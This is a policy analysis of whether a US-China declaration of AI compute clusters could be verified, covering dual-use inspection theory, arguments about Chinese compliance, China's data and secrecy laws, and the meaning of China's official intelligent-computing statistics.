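Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, separate two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert civilian versions to military use. Integration is how widely armies and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector would learn by looking at it.

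Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 weapon technologies of the modern era, some of which changed category over time. The results fall into four groups:

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements with varied monitoring | Warships: agreements checked by national intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Space technology from 1970, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

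They call the last group a "dead zone" because states there need close inspection but cannot risk it. The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons posed both difficulties. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections might disclose too much about American space systems.

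Nuclear inspections worked better, even though a civilian enrichment plant can also make material for a bomb. Nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors at such a plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in the 1960s that the Soviets would use the inspections for industrial espionage, but they did not raise wider military risks.

On most of these measures, military and civilian uses of a shared AI cluster are hard to tell apart. The chips look the same, the same companies develop the software, and converting the cluster to military use may require only a new customer account. Deployment is the exception, since an army can keep its clusters on its own bases. AI also has many uses in both armies and economies. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect limits on military AI to run into insurmountable problems, and suggest that states regulate behavior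 instead of capabilities.

Their forecast applies less directly to declarations of compute. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data, and they considered limits on military uses, which require an inspector to know what an AI system is for. To check a list of clusters, an inspector needs to know only how many chips there are. The dead zone is a better comparison for checking which runs served the army, or for inspecting a site that holds both army and company data. States could make such a site easier to inspect by moving military work to separate buildings, but fusion's shared computing centers combine military and civilian work.

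### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

New technology could help solve this problem, since a good enough sensor might let inspectors learn only what they need to know, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that it could also make the problem worse. Daley considers an agreement much like the reference case, except that runs are declared in advance, and assumes that both sides want the warning this would give.

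Software that is better at spotting an undeclared run is also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. The other side can also store the data and analyze it years later with better tools. A cautious state therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt and demand more intrusive access, which makes the first state even more cautious.

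In the invented case above, suppose a state hands over ten kinds of data, which give inspectors a 70% chance of detecting a violation. Better software raises this to 85%. If the state responds by handing over only four kinds, and these give inspectors at most a 60% chance even with the new software, detection falls below the 69% that the deal needs.

Daley claims that this can happen, but the Cold War offers evidence on the other side. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while similar talks succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that missiles moved into silos and became easier to tell from space rockets. On either account, observation from outside was enough, and the watched state could not stop it by handing over less data. Daley's loop applies to information a state gives voluntarily, and checking the list of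 runs would mostly require that kind of information. The sensor proposed for missile plants in the 1980s shows that well-designed equipment can make agreement easier even when a state has to provide the information itself.

Daley would require monitoring equipment to have "filterability", meaning that it separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state confirm what was collected. Daley regards it as conjecture whether this can work for frontier compute against a hostile state. Even if it did, states would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismology could not determine which number was right. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have required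 inspections.

### The charge that Beijing would sign and cheat

The arguments so far could hold even if the Chinese government were honest but unable to prove it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect it to be dishonest. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that Beijing favors AI agreements because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips and would gain by slowing everyone else down.

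They give several kinds of evidence for this. One is trade, where they say China accepts the benefits of agreements and uses its power to block enforcement. As an example, they cite an article on the decline of Lucent, an American telecom equipment maker. If their account is right, it helps show whether Beijing keeps its promises, but it is poor evidence on whether inspectors would detect a false list of clusters.

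Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, though they acknowledge that the other powers knew of these violations and lacked the will to act. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the intrusive supervision of German forces had worked while it lasted. Versailles is therefore a warning about failing to act on known violations. For the Cold War, Dodge and Hochberg point to the Soviet Union's poor record of complying with arms treaties. This is more relevant to whether declarations are reliable, although the record of chemical-weapons declarations, including China's, would be a better test.

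Dodge and Hochberg's most recent evidence concerns chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading manufacturers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese organizations have also sought to use restricted chips through foreign cloud services. These cases show that suppliers' records can be wrong about where chips end up, which makes a Chinese declaration harder for outsiders to check. They do not show China breaking an agreement, because it never agreed to the American rules that these buyers were avoiding. The same leaks would also undermine Dodge and Hochberg's preferred policy of denying China the chips.

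They also argue that AI is impossible to verify because one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". By their own account, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. It is a good objection to a ban on certain uses, but a weaker one to a declaration of compute, which is largely a list of inventory.

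None of this evidence concerns a Chinese declaration that inspectors found to be false, so the argument rests on institutions and incentives. The institutional part is strong, because a Chinese company ordered to lie would have nowhere to appeal. The incentive to cheat is less clear. A country that is behind gains from an agreement that slows the leader even if both sides keep it, so Beijing could want talks whether or not it plans to cheat. MIRI, an American AI safety institute, collects Chinese leaders' statements of support for AI governance in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but a government that intended to cheat would make such statements too.

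### Beijing's own reasons for distrust

Chinese scholars describe the distrust as mutual. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, favors cooperation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) notes that a Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao calls American policy contradictory because Washington wants to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, but also criticizes Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks.

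Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says the policies of three American administrations share the premise that China is the main strategic competitor in AI. A reader who accepts this would expect American inspectors to collect whatever they could. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua writes that the difficulty of verifying arms and the lack of trust make dialogue on AI and nuclear weapons harder. Sun's comments appear in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a 2026 report on AI in the two countries from the Center for International Security and Strategy, and add that neither side can be very open about such sensitive weapons in the short term.

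The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives these suspicions a factual basis. A neutral inspectorate might ease them, but Coe and Vaynman warn that it works only if both sides believe that it will report cheating and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it. China would also have trouble confirming an American declaration, because classified data centers would probably stay closed to its inspectors.

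Some Chinese researchers are nevertheless working on verification with foreign colleagues. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses checks based on oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could develop the tools in a way that both trust, since equipment built by only one of them would invite the kind of suspicion the inspectors in Iraq faced.

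## What can outsiders still learn about Chinese companies under China's secrecy laws?

Outsiders can still learn who owns a large commercial data center in China, roughly how big it is and often who supplied its equipment, but they can learn much less about who uses the chips. Chinese law is part of the reason. Since 2021 Beijing has adopted or tightened rules on what companies may tell foreigners, and these rules would also apply to a cluster operator who wanted to answer an inspector.

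### What the laws forbid

The Data Security Law, in force since September 1, 2021, covers any record of information, including a printed list of chips or a training log. Article 36 bars organizations and individuals from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. According to the translation in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). In serious cases the maximum is 5 million yuan, and the company can lose its license. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) classes the article as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from obeying foreign legal demands. The American law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out that the law does not identify the authority that gives approval.

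Article 36 does not cover requests from researchers or journalists. A separate provision restricts sending "important data" to anyone abroad, and each region and ministry writes its own catalog of what counts. A chip count could therefore appear in one province's catalog but not another's.

The National People's Congress' revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which took effect on July 1, 2023, reaches further. Besides state secrets and intelligence, it protects "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". Under the law, stealing, spying out, or illegally buying or providing such material is espionage even if the foreign organization behind it is not a spy agency. A consultancy that paid an engineer for a data center's customer list could fall under this definition. State security officers can also examine electronic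 equipment, demand documents and stop a suspect from leaving China. Individuals whose acts fall short of a crime can be detained for up to 15 days and fined, but courts can impose life imprisonment or death for the most serious offenses.

The American government, analysts and lawyers called the revisions to China's anti-espionage law vague, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023). Chinese secrecy law was already vague. A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law* explains that courts could already treat unmarked material as a state secret if the person who supplied it knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a commercial database of Chinese oil wells. Xue's defenders said officials had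 classified the database only after the sale.

The third law concerns state secrets themselves, and its revised version took effect on May 1, 2024. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) allows officials to classify matters of economic development, science and technology, as well as defense, if a leak could harm national security and interests. The Central Military Commission, which commands the army, decides what counts as a military secret. The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) contains several provisions that would affect clusters:

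- Companies need a secrecy license for weapons research or for building classified computer systems, and their government clients must sign secrecy agreements with them.
- Nobody may open a closed site to outsiders without official approval.
- Staff in secret posts need permission to travel abroad, and restrictions on their travel and employment continue for a period after they leave.
- Government bodies must protect data that become secret when someone combines them.

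The last provision is awkward for a declaration of compute, which combines data by design. A national list of clusters, chips and users might be a state secret even if the size of any one cluster is harmless.

The revised law also mentions "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if leaked. Law firms mostly agree about the text but differ in emphasis. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* treats most of the changes as modernization. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* advises multinational companies to keep their investigations of Chinese businesses inside China as far as possible. According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, "work secrets" is an old civil-service concept aimed at government bodies.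 If so, the provision is less of a concern for an ordinary cloud company than for a city government that has financed a computing center.

The law also sets some limits on secrecy. Officials must review their classified matters every year and face discipline if a wrong classification has serious consequences. Classification rules from 2025 call for secrecy to be minimal and precise. Outsiders cannot enforce these limits, because the secrecy authorities settle disputes over what is secret.

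### What listed companies may leave out

Companies that sell shares have to publish more than others, so their exemptions from disclosure matter most to anyone trying to count chips. China's secrecy rules for companies listed abroad took effect on March 31, 2023. Such a company needs approval before it gives state secrets or government work secrets to anyone, including a foreign regulator, according to a comparison of the draft and final rules by the Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices. Audit papers produced in China must stay there unless the authorities agree to release them.

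Since July 1, 2025, companies listed in mainland China have had a single set of disclosure exemptions under a rule from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). They leave out state secrets and may withhold trade secrets whose publication could cause serious harm. They can use code names, give only totals or remove the key details. The rule's examples of what a company might withhold include the names of customers and suppliers, which an analyst would need to link a cluster to the army or to a chip maker. Secrecy requirements already limit what companies licensed to make weapons disclose when they first sell shares, according to Han Kun's guide to such listings.

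The CSRC introduced the new rule partly because it suspected some companies of abusing the exemptions to avoid their disclosure duties. Each company must now log what it withholds, keep the log for at least ten years and send it to regulators after every periodic report. Outsiders cannot see these logs. If the Chinese government wanted to prove its declaration honest, it could use them to find military customers that companies had left out of their accounts.

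### Enforcement since 2023

In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. That July the city's statistics bureau ordered Mintz to pay about $1.5 million for conducting "foreign-related" surveys without a permit. The five employees were free by March 2025.

In May 2023 state security officers searched several offices of Capvision, a consultancy that pays industry specialists to advise investors. State television broadcast the searches and accused the firm of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information, including on defense. It also reported that one specialist, a researcher at a state-owned company, had been sentenced to six years in prison. Capvision publicly promised to comply with national security rules. The searches took place before the revised Counterespionage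 Law came into force, so the authorities did not need its wider definition of espionage to carry them out.

Access to Chinese databases narrowed in the same months. From April 2023 CNKI, the country's largest academic database, suspended foreign access to several collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wind, a leading supplier of financial data, stopped giving some overseas clients certain information, such as company registration details. In August 2023 the government also stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record 21.3% in June. It resumed publication in January 2024 with a new method that excluded students. The government could also stop publishing its figures for computing power, since no law obliges it to continue.

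Arrests have continued. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug maker Astellas to three and a half years for espionage. In June 2026 China detained U Min Zin, an American citizen who founded a think tank on Myanmar, on suspicion of espionage and endangering national security, according to CBS News' *China arrests U.S. researcher on suspicion of "espionage and endangering national security"* (2026).

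None of these cases concerned a data center, but Mintz and Capvision both gathered information through people inside China. Reading published tenders from abroad probably carries little legal danger, but telephoning an engineer at a computing center could put that engineer at serious risk. Journalists therefore lose much of the follow-up work they would normally do to confirm a document. The danger to insiders also weakens any scheme that relies on whistleblowers.

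### Beijing's reasons

The secrecy administration explained the 2024 revision by saying that digital technology had made state secrets harder to manage, according to China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024). Another China Daily article refers to new security challenges at home and abroad. The Data Security Law has broader aims, including promoting the use of data, and it commits the state to help write international rules on data security. The government's website, gov.cn, describes the 2023 measures on overseas listings as part of an effort to expand cooperation with foreign regulators.

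The Ministry of State Security uses individual cases to justify its suspicion of consultancies. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026) retells the case of a researcher surnamed Zhang, who had worked on a classified project in China. While Zhang was abroad, a man claiming to be a project manager at an investment consulting firm offered generous pay for advice on academic topics. Zhang accepted and later disclosed details of Chinese research. After returning to a job in the defense industry, Zhang reported the contact and escaped prosecution.

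Only the ministry's account of this case is public, but the general concern is reasonable because the CIA has openly published Chinese-language videos to recruit officials. That concern explains the pressure on firms that pay insiders for information much better than it explains why the government withheld an unemployment rate.

### What remains open

Many public records have survived, mostly because China's own investors, suppliers and local governments need them:

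- Listed companies still report their capital spending and major contracts. Alibaba and Baidu also file annual reports in the United States.
- State-owned companies and public bodies publish tenders and the names of winning bidders. The army does so too, and the notices that McFaul and colleagues collected run to December 2024, well after the revised Counterespionage Law took effect.
- Local governments publish land sales and register investment projects. A project that uses more than about 5 million kilowatt-hours a year generally needs an energy review, and some authorities post the results.
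- The national company register gives shareholders and directors, though foreigners have had trouble reaching the commercial services that make it easy to search.
- Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, except for those on defense inventions.
- Job advertisements give a site's location and often the type of chip that its engineers must know.

A data center that China Mobile opened in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, in 2024 shows how much outsiders can learn from such records. The owner is easy to establish because China Mobile is a state-owned telecom company with shares listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai. The company announced that the site had about 20,000 AI chips, over 85% of them Chinese-made, and a total speed of 6.7 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision.

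The total speed divided by the number of chips is about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, or a third of an H100. That is close to the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B, so the claim that most of the chips are Chinese is plausible. The site amounts to about 6,700 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the 29,000 in the reference case. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 14 months. If each chip needs about one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws some 20 megawatts, or 175 million kilowatt-hours a year, which is far above the level that triggers an energy review.

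China Mobile's procurement figures give a partial check on the numbers it reports. In 2024 the company sought nearly 8,000 AI servers for its computing centers, which would mean about 64,000 chips at eight chips per server. An analyst could compare this total with the sites that the company has announced and look for any chips unaccounted for. The public figures would not show who rents the machines in Hohhot, whether the army is among the customers or what anyone has trained there, so they would help to check a list of clusters but would be almost no help in checking a list of training runs.

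Local records can also contain information that Beijing might prefer to omit. In July 2025 Bloomberg journalists used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for 39 data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai. The plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules barred from export to China. The journalists could not confirm that the chips had arrived, so the documents are evidence only of intentions. Even so, a national declaration that left out these sites would have conflicted with approvals from local officials. Officials can stop publishing such records, however, and an agreement that made the records more important to foreign governments would give them a new reason to do so.

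### What an inspector would run into

Even if the United States and China signed the agreement in the reference case, without implementing rules the operator of a site like the one in Hohhot would risk breaking Chinese law by answering most of an inspector's questions.

| Inspector's request | Main legal obstacle | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and training logs | Data Security Law, Articles 31 and 36 | Standing approval from a named ministry |
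| Entry to a closed site | State Secrets Law, Article 40 | An order that opens the site to inspectors |
| Records of military customers | State Secrets Law, Articles 15 and 42 | A decision by the Central Military Commission |
| Interviews with staff in secret posts | State Secrets Law, Article 43 | A written release from secrecy duties |
| Network taps or power sensors | Counterespionage Law, Articles 15 and 25 | Advance clearance by the Ministry of State Security |

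The equipment is on this list because the Counterespionage Law bans the illegal use of specialized spying devices, and the ministry decides which devices those are. Ministry officers can also examine electronic equipment and seize it if they find a danger to national security that the owner does not correct.

For commercial sites, Beijing could probably remove the legal obstacles without amending a statute. Article 36 of the Data Security Law already directs Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties that China has joined, and it may not apply to inspectors from an international body, although it would clearly apply to American export-control officers. The State Secrets Law requires officials to disclose information when laws or administrative regulations require it, and leaves the terms for giving secrets to foreigners to further regulations. The Counterespionage Law punishes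 people who provide material "illegally", and an operator with official authorization would not be acting illegally. A single regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, could therefore require operators to report their clusters, name the ministry that handles requests and authorize answers to accredited inspectors. The secrecy administration would also have to ensure that its lists of secret matters did not cover the declared figures.

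Military use is harder to disclose, because the State Council does not decide what counts as a military secret. If the army rented part of a commercial cluster, the operator could report every chip in the building and still be unable to name the customer. Either the Central Military Commission would have to change its own rules, or the agreement would have to let inspectors confirm the chip count without learning the customer's identity.

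Even a generous regulation would leave the authorities wide discretion. The secrecy administration could decide that a particular answer was secret. Decisions in reviews under the Data Security Law cannot be appealed, and the Ministry of State Security can refuse entry to any foreigner it thinks may endanger national security. China could use any of these powers to block an inspection without breaking its own law. An agreement would need to bar parties from using domestic secrecy law to refuse an inspection, and the National People's Congress, which passed these laws, would be the natural body to ratify the agreement.

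Such an arrangement has a precedent. For years China kept American inspectors away from the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. A 2020 American law then put those companies at risk of expulsion from American exchanges. In August 2022 the two governments signed a protocol, and that autumn inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, examined two firms' work in Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access. In its first reports, the board identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had reviewed, so the access was more than a formality.

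A 2009 Chinese regulation required Chinese regulators to lead any inspection on Chinese soil, but the 2023 version dropped that requirement. Foreign regulators must still work through agreed channels, and a Chinese company or auditor needs official consent before cooperating with them. China's main overseas listing rules, also issued in 2023, base this cooperation on reciprocity, and an agreement on compute would have to offer reciprocity too.

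The precedent is weakest for the most sensitive organizations. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would eventually put their audits beyond the inspectors' reach. An agreement on compute could not let a state withdraw its most sensitive clusters from inspection in this way.

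## What do China's official computing-power figures measure?

China already publishes a figure that resembles part of a declaration. Every few months, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) gives a national total for "intelligent computing", meaning the combined peak speed of the country's AI chips. The total was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June. If the total is measured at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about a thousandth of an EFLOPS, the March figure equals roughly 1.9 million H100s. A single cluster at the reference case's threshold would make up about 1.5% of the March total.

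The United States publishes no official total like China's. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure and measure it by different standards, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post. An inspector who wanted to check a declaration against the Chinese total would need to know which machines it counts, who reported them and at what precision their computing power was measured.

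### The national network

Much of this capacity belongs to a program called East Data, West Computing. Beijing launched it in February 2022 to move data processing from the crowded east to inland regions with plentiful renewable power and cooler weather. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) compares it with earlier national projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

The program has eight hubs. Four are in populous regions with high demand: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The others are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Within the hubs, planners designated ten "clusters", such as Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Gui'an in Guizhou. These are zones containing many data centers, so a single zone could hold several clusters as a declaration would define the term.

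Gao and Xiang (2026) report in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* that the eight hubs and three newer zones held more than 85% of national AI capacity at the end of July 2026. In the newer zones, computing and electricity supply are planned together. An inspector could start with the hubs and zones, but the hubs cover vast regions, so this narrows the search less than the percentage suggests.

The government is joining these sites into one network, so that a customer in Shanghai can rent chips in Gansu. In April 2026 it made computing one of "six networks" of basic infrastructure, alongside water and power grids, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

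In June, Bloomberg reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on the network over five years. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) reports that at least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers, which would squeeze out Nvidia and AMD. According to The Decoder, most of the money would come from ultra-long-term government bonds and state investment funds. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and link them by 2028.

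According to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), officials had already projected the same 2 trillion yuan in January 2025, and the largest American cloud companies were set to spend $760 billion in 2026 alone. The plan was still a draft in June. MIIT's own five-year plan for the communications sector, published in September, sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). It also calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure of all kinds.

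The 80% rule would matter more to a declaration than the money, because it would leave fewer foreign shipments to check the entries against. But the state telecom companies' role would help, because Beijing could list most of the network's sites by asking two or three operators.

### How officials build the total

The glossary to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) defines computing power as the speed of the servers in data centers. The national total adds together general-purpose computing, supercomputing and intelligent computing. Intelligent computing covers graphics processors (GPUs) and other chips suited to AI. The definition does not separate chips that can train a frontier model from chips that can only run a small one, so an old GPU adds to the total in proportion to its speed.

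The clearest evidence on who reports computing power comes from another agency, the National Data Administration, set up in 2023 to coordinate the country's data infrastructure. Under its 2025 survey rules, national laboratories, centrally owned state enterprises, some banks and many technology companies report their computing power every year. Technology companies report only if their revenue exceeds 20 million yuan (about $3 million) and they spend at least a tenth of it on data research and products. The survey excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

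This survey is probably not the only source of the headline total, since MIIT updates its figure several times a year. It does show what kind of information officials collect:

- Respondents give one number for all their processors, ordinary ones included, and the form does not specify a precision.
- A separate question covers the share of servers meant for AI. Technology companies calculate this share from the servers' storage space, which says little about their speed.
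- Respondents give their main business address but not the location of their data centers, and they do not name their chips.
- Laboratories report rented capacity as well as their own, so an official who added up every return could count the same chip twice.
- Companies outside the technology sector that have built their own computing centers fill in a form with no question about computing power. A carmaker's training cluster could be missing for this reason.
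- State enterprises and technology companies put forecasts for the next year in a separate column, which should keep planned capacity out of the current total.

Gao and Xiang's report describes the hubs' capacity as already built. That description excludes planned capacity but includes idle chips.

### From EFLOPS to chips

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact, so the same chip has several peak speeds. The March total could therefore represent very different amounts of hardware, depending on the precision used.

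| Precision assumed | Peak speed of one H100 (FLOP a second) | H100-equivalents in 1,882 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.067 × 10^15 | 28 million |
| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 1.9 million |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 0.95 million |

The 16-bit row is almost certainly the right one. A Xinhua report (2026) labels the June total as 16-bit, and the March total falls between that figure and the 16-bit total of 1,590 EFLOPS that the National Data Administration's *Digital China Development Report* gives for the end of 2025.

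Individual operators may still report wrong figures. Chip makers also advertise a 16-bit speed that assumes the chip can skip zeros, which doubles the figure for an H100. An operator who copied that speed onto a form would report twice the site's real capacity.

The number of physical chips is also uncertain. If every AI chip in China were as slow as the average one at China Mobile's Hohhot site, the March total would represent 5.6 million chips. An inspector who counts hardware would need to know the mix of chip types.

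Even the official series changed its measure. At the end of 2024 MIIT put the country's total computing power at 280 EFLOPS, including 90 for AI, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Six months later the AI figure alone was 788 EFLOPS, as Gu (2025) reported in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. Capacity cannot have grown almost ninefold in half a year. The older figures were probably at 32 bits, the precision Hanso gives for the government's target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025. The Beijing municipal government also uses 32 bits in its definitions.

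The later figures do share one scale, since the 177% growth that MIIT reported for the year to June 2026 matches the rise from 788 to 2,185. If capacity had grown at that pace in early 2025, it would have risen by about two-thirds in six months, and the change of measure would account for the remaining fivefold increase. A foreign analyst who read 90 and 788 as one series would have seen an alarming build-up that did not happen. To prevent such mistakes, an agreement would have to specify the precision or count chips by model.

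A similar mismatch explains The Star's headline about "dark" computing power. The article compares MIIT's total of 1,882 EFLOPS with the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers tested at 64 bits, and estimates that the total would be between 120 and 230 EFLOPS at that precision. Most of the remaining gap is unsurprising, because the Top500 includes only machines that their owners submit, and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best ones.

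Gu reported that the research company IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, put China's AI capacity at 725 EFLOPS in 2024 and forecast 1,037 for 2025. The official figure for the end of 2025 was about 53% above that forecast, though the comparison is rough. Companies may have installed more chips than IDC expected, or officials may have found and counted more of them. If the official series is accurate, China added the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in the year to June 2026, despite American export controls. Estimates of chip ownership based on sales would be a better test because they do not depend on Chinese reports.

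The government's own agencies also disagree. For the end of June, MIIT reported 2,185 EFLOPS, while the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave a total of 2,400, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). The two bodies may count different facilities. But the 215 EFLOPS difference equals seven clusters at the reference case's threshold, so neither total is precise enough to show whether a declaration has left out a cluster.

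### Local incentives and idle capacity

Local governments have good reasons to make their computing capacity look large. A high total helps a city attract investors and central support, and until now exaggerating it has carried little risk abroad. In its 2023 plan, MIIT promised to regularly publish an index evaluating computing power nationwide, and provinces advertise their positions on it. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports second place on the index and a total of 88.29 EFLOPS. Hohhot wants to become a "world computing valley". According to Lian (2026), it has set aside 128 million yuan ($19 million) a year to support the industry and created a 3 billion yuan investment fund.

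Local totals are hard to reconcile, though this doesn't prove that any city has inflated its figures. Hohhot reports more than 125 EFLOPS, 96% of it for AI. Jiangsu, a rich province with 284 data centers, reports about 66 EFLOPS for AI. Hohhot may have almost twice as much AI compute as Jiangsu, since national policy favors Inner Mongolia, where power is cheap. The two governments may also have measured at different precisions.

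Rapid building can also leave chips idle. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, wrote that utilization varied widely among AI computing centers. It said that centers built by local governments or state investment platforms, in particular, needed to deliver more value. The national average looks healthier. MIIT put the utilization of all computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). In 2021 the government set a target of 60% for data-center racks.

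It is unclear what the 71.4% utilization rate measures. The Beijing municipal government defines a data center's utilization as the share of its racks that are in use, and MIIT's 2023 plan used a similar indicator. On that definition, a rack full of idle servers would probably count as used, and the other 28.6% would be empty racks, which add nothing to the EFLOPS total. If the rate instead means that machines are busy 71.4% of the time, and if AI chips match the average, about 625 EFLOPS are idle at any moment, equal to about 21 clusters at the threshold.

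The distinction matters for compute accounting, because an operator whose chips really stood idle has no finished work to show inspectors.

An agreement would reverse the incentives, because local officials would have a reason to report less if large totals brought inspections or limits. Their earlier announcements would then be useful evidence for checking what they declared. If Jiangsu declared 40 EFLOPS after advertising 88, it would have to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, since the first figure could have been inflated or measured at another precision. Beijing would benefit from correcting its published totals before signing, because an honest declaration could otherwise look like concealment.

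### What Beijing can see for itself

The central government has tried for some time not to rely only on local reports. The 2023 plan told officials to monitor how many data center racks were in use and to examine new projects more closely in areas where less than half were. This probably discouraged some wasteful building, but it also gave local officials a reason to report that their racks were full.

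Newer systems collect data directly from computing centers. By the end of July 2026, a national monitoring and scheduling platform covered 1,450 (59%) of the 2,450 EFLOPS that the National Data Administration counted. A month later, the National Supercomputing Internet, a service that pools about 250,000 GPU cards, joined a trial version of the platform, according to TMTPost. In September, MIIT announced that it had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide", as reported in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The 59% coverage and MIIT's nationwide claim can both be true only if MIIT's monitoring is broader and less detailed than the data agency's.

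The unmonitored 1,000 EFLOPS could contain 34 clusters at the threshold. Beijing presumably depends on what operators and provinces choose to report about these machines.

The chips outside the system may be the ones that matter most to an agreement. Officials designed the platforms to match customers with spare capacity, and the government's action plan for linking computing power concentrates on "public" computing resources. It calls for common identifiers for these by 2026 and standardized links nationwide by 2028. A company that rents out chips has a commercial reason to join, but a frontier developer that needs all its chips for its own models has much less reason, so its clusters may be the least visible. Progress has also been uneven. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) acknowledges wide gaps between regions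 and several practical constraints on moving work between them.

### The figures as a draft declaration

The published statistics provide a total but little else that the form in the reference case requires. The gaps have different causes, corresponding to the three failures described earlier: a government may withhold what it knows, not know, or be unable to prove what it says.

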